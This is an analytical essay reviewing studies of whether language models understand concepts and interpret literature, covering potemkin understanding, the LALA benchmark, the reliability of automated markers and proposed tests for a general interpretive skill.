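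Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept such as the haiku, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The one correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of all interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that this set is small, because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake every time.

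A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* that only a person with the correct interpretation can answer correctly throughout:

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

In the following invented example, people make only two mistakes about haiku, and each column asks whether a poem is one.

| Interpretation | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | Lines of 4, 4 and 4 | 5, 7 and 5, in capital letters |
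|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person who expects 5, 8 and 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine misled by capital letters | Yes | No | No | No |

The second question alone is a keystone for people, because both human mistakes produce a wrong answer to it. The machine answers it correctly but is wrong about the poem in capitals. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

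Their main result is that keystones are a valid test for machines if *F*<sub>l</sub>, the set of interpretations that language models can have, is the same as *F*<sub>h</sub>, the set that people can have. This is because a machine that answers the keystone correctly would then have an interpretation that a person could have, and the only such interpretation that passes is the correct one.

They claim more strongly in their abstract that human exams are valid for machines only if machines misunderstand in the ways humans do. The theorem doesn't prove this, because an exam could also work for machines that err in strange ways, provided that at least one question catches each error, as the question about capitals would here. Such an exam is hard to write in practice. Teachers know from long experience which mistakes pupils make and can choose questions accordingly, but nobody has comparable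 knowledge of machines' mistakes.

The framework suits a haiku better than a reading of a poem because it needs one correct function, and critics don't agree on whether the last line of "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" is consoling. It is also so strict that a poet who miscounts one syllable has departed from *f*\*, though nobody would say she doesn't know what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often a candidate who passes goes on to fail, which is what matters for a real exam.

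### Defining a technique and using it

They took a correct definition as the keystone, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku has usually understood what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 211 of the 224 definitions right, or 94.2 percent. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

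- Classifying: is this an example of the concept? For each literary technique there were five true examples and five false ones, some of them from recent poetry competitions.
- Generating: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it doesn't. For literature, this meant completing an example with key words missing.

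The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, but they are not on the same scale. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there to make 1 mean no better than chance:

classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got 27.5 percent of these questions wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40 percent of the time when they had to generate or edit.

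The table gives the results for literary techniques as plain percentages of wrong answers, with the classification rates halved.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 42 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.5 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 25 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 17 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 64 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 32.5 | 67 | 44 |

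DeepSeek-R1 was the best at classifying and the worst at editing, so success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. The individual figures are rough, though. Each model wrote at most one example per technique, so a single answer changes its generation score by about eight points.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third. But when it had to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft", even though it correctly said, when asked, that these words don't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions are, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query which was which. For literary techniques, GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its own examples and non-examples 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 or 3 percent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1,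 which reason at length before answering.

### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that models differ from people, but they tested no people. Instead, they print some of the models' failures and say that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them. That is convincing for the example of "out" and "soft". It is less convincing for a Shakespearean sonnet, which many people could define from memory without being able to write a line of iambic pentameter. Other people use hyperbaton, an unusual order of words for emphasis, without being able to define it. Students who memorize definitions for an exam are a familiar example of people with potemkin understanding.

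Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which a model had to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before it counted as having passed. They did this to address the objection that a definition alone is too easy an initial test. The added requirement only modestly improved the model's chances of getting ten more questions right. So the models' failures don't come just from an easy initial test, but this simulation has no human results for comparison either.

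Some failures may have had little to do with the concept. The conditions for generating included "Do not use any adjectives", so a model that wrote a good paradox with one adjective could have failed. Most of the techniques, such as the haiku, the anapest and leaving out conjunctions, are also matters of form. Accismus, pretending to refuse something one wants, is closer to what a reader of Austen has to recognise.

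All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. The closest thing to a retest is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which compared how well models recognise what someone in a story thinks with how well they use this to predict or judge what the person does. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21 to 72 points, with a Llama model scoring 99.4 percent on recognition and 27.5 percent on application. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on part of a third, a Qwen model did better at the applied questions. Various interventions partly closed the gap. Some recent models therefore recognise mental states better than they apply that knowledge, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

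### Failure with something behind it

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the facade metaphor's implication that nothing lies behind a correct definition. They argue that when a model works by a mix of mechanisms, those it uses to explain a rhyme scheme may have little to do with those it uses to write the poem. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and detect its own mistake, so it had some relevant ability, but that ability did not control what it wrote.

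A model can have a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. The mechanism may stay inactive or start from a wrong account of the case, other mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have too little room for computation. In one experiment on matching brackets, researchers strengthened a model's reliable mechanisms and raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

They also report a new finding about the system that learned to predict taxi routes and seemed to have an impossible street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the system's internal activity. The errors came from a separate mechanism that tracked the taxi's position and became unreliable on unusually long trips and forced detours. A model theorist who had concluded from the mistakes that the system never understood the city's layout would have to reconsider.

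Success can also mislead. A small model reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it depended heavily on the actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that the abilities to explain, do, predict and correct are imperfectly correlated even in people. But the correlation is strong enough for a teacher to test one and assume the others. If it is weaker in models, we need separate evidence to infer from a high RELiC score that a model has other interpretive abilities, or from a low score that it lacks them. This matters most if understanding a text consists of having those abilities, as ability accounts hold.

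### The LALA benchmark

The broadest recent test with a literary part is the LALA benchmark of Foster and colleagues, although only two of the eleven experts who wrote its 236 questions were literary scholars. Six of the experts marked the 17 models' responses against the question writers' ideal answers, giving 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for an incomplete or partly wrong one, and 2 for a satisfactory one. The percentages are shares of the maximum score, so a model that got 1 on every question would score 50%.

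GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also marked answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions, with up to ten versions of each. The table gives both sets of marks for some of the models on those 222 questions.

| Model | Human markers (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol as marker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1 | 41.6 |
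| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The last two are base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had post-training, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions. Ministral's base and instruct versions are the same size, so size can't explain the 32-point gap between them.

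Human markers gave the 17 models an average of 45.3 percent for logic, 39.2 for linguistics and 36.9 for questions about texts. The average for the 40 questions on literary analysis was 35.1 percent, but it would be a little over 39 without the two base models, which scored almost nothing. The automated marker's scores suggest that the literary analysis answers fell short mainly in accuracy, which averaged 37 percent, and in covering the points in the ideal answer, which averaged 28. Relevance averaged 84 percent.

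One question gave the models Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot's reply and asked them to analyze the change. The markers wanted an account of how the new style alters the speech's meaning and turns it into parody. All 17 models got zero, as did 168 of the 170 answers to the reworded versions. The other two got partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice.

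Failing to check a familiar interpretation against the words was a common error outside literature too. In one logic question, an argument moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Thirteen of the 17 answers got partial credit. Models often recognised the standard pattern of argument but didn't explain the change of tense.

### What the automated markers missed

GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, marked the same reworded answers. In one question, Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's telephone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained instead that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener, though the scene contains no record or song.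 Qwen gave this answer full marks, and Sol gave it zero.

Sol's ranking of the 17 models had a correlation of 0.988 with the human ranking, compared with 0.819 for Qwen's, which makes Sol look much more trustworthy. But Sol agreed much less with the human markers about individual questions. On one question about literature, the models averaged 88 percent from the humans and 2 percent from Sol. On another, about word meaning, they averaged zero from the humans and 47 percent from Sol. The humans marked answers to the original questions and Sol marked answers to the reworded ones, so either the rewording changed the meaning of the questions or Sol and the humans used different marking criteria.

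A ranking can be valid despite this, because a strong model tends to beat a weak one under almost any marking scheme. Claims about which skills models have and lack are less reliable, since they depend on the marks for particular questions. The human marks also have limits, because each answer got only one human score, the markers could see which model had written it, and Foster and colleagues couldn't measure how much the markers agreed.

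### Whether the skills arrive one at a time

Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal and doesn't produce a general ability to interpret language. If they are right, a model that does well on RELiC may have learned only to do RELiC. Their main evidence is that base models do very badly, scores are uneven across fields, and larger models don't get significantly more partial credit.

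Another possible explanation for the base models' poor results is that a base model may continue the text instead of answering the question, even if it could have worked out the answer. Foster and colleagues suggest that post-training makes linguistic knowledge "accessible and usable", which implies that the models had some of that knowledge already. They also tested only two base models and limited both to shorter answers than the post-trained versions.

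The evidence on model size is weak because the amount of partial credit is an odd measure of skill. As a model improves, some of its zeros become ones and some of its ones become twos, so the number of ones may hardly change. When Foster and colleagues used average scores and included estimated sizes for the three proprietary models, larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But the relationship was not significant among the 14 models of known size.

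Uneven scores do fit the piecemeal view, but a general skill would also produce them if some fields had harder questions. A simple model of test results makes this precise. If *p* is the chance of full credit, *s* is a general skill and *d* is the difficulty of the field, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s* − *d*

*p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of full credit. If this model holds, the odds of a more skilled group should exceed those of a less skilled group by the same factor in every field, because *d* cancels out. Foster and colleagues report how often two groups of models earned full credit for the particular skills each question tested. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

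| Group | Logic | Linguistics | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three proprietary models (%) | 73.3 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Twelve open post-trained models (%) | 47.1 | 34.1 | 27.4 |
| Ratio of the two groups' odds | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The ratio is almost constant, so on average the proprietary models outscore the others by about the same proportion in every field, including logic and literature. Both groups score lower on questions about texts. These averages could hide individual models with opposite strengths, and some questions count towards more than one field, so scores for each model in each field would be a better test. But the published pattern fits one general skill at least as well as several separate ones.

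The models' common error supports the same conclusion. If they fail in logic, conversation and Shakespeare because they don't check a familiar reading against the words, they have one general weakness rather than several missing skills.

People also perform unevenly across tasks, as the KRISTEVA evaluators' scores for ranking features and contexts showed. No people took LALA, so we can't tell whether the models' scores are more uneven than a linguist's or a literary scholar's would be. The contributors wrote questions in their own specialities, so a Shakespeare scholar might do badly on the questions about modal logic.

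Marking against one ideal answer could also make a competent reader seem inconsistent. The markers accepted equivalent wordings, and for about 50 questions the ideal answer was only an example. But on the rest, a good analysis that left out the author's main point would lose marks. Human scores on the same questions would also help here, by showing how often one expert thinks of the points another considers essential.

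### What would show a general skill

Scores on new tasks are better at testing whether a model reads unfamiliar texts well than at testing the other things that "applying general theories of interpretation" might mean. A good study would give the same few dozen models several interpretive tasks that differ in form, all based on texts the models haven't seen. The models could find a critic's missing quotation, answer an open question, judge whether a passage supports a claim, and say how a reading would change if the scene were different.

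If interpretation is a distinct skill, scores on these tasks should go together more closely than the models' general ability predicts. The standard way to check is a partial correlation:

*r*<sub>*xy*·*g*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*xy*</sub> − *r*<sub>*xg*</sub>*r*<sub>*yg*</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>*xg*</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − *r*<sub>*yg*</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Here *x* and *y* are scores on two interpretive tasks, and *g* is a general score from tests of other things. Suppose each task correlates with the general score at 0.89. Even if the two tasks correlate with each other at 0.79, the partial correlation is about zero, and general ability explains the whole relationship. If they correlate at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.52, and the tasks share something beyond general ability.

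*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation in scores. After removing the influence of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, one factor still explained 76.8 percent. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of literary interpretation. Such a study would need to compare models released at about the same time, so that general progress didn't produce the correlation between tasks. The sample would still be selective because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out, developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests.

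Comparing models still can't show whether the abilities are linked within any one model. Testing for that link requires several tasks about the same passages. Suppose a model finds the critic's quotation for 60 of 100 passages and correctly explains 60 of the 100. If the two abilities are unrelated, it should do both for about 36 passages. If both depend on the same understanding of the passage, the number should be closer to 60. Easy passages would also raise the overlap, so the tester should compare passages that are equally hard for other models.

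The most direct test of carry-over would be to train a model further only on finding missing quotations, then see whether it improves at the other tasks. To control for the benefit of extra reading, a second copy could get the same amount of training on novels and criticism with no quotations removed. If the first copy improved more than the second at explaining irony and rejecting false claims, finding quotations would have to draw on something those tasks also need. If it improved only at finding quotations, it would probably have learned more about what critics quote.
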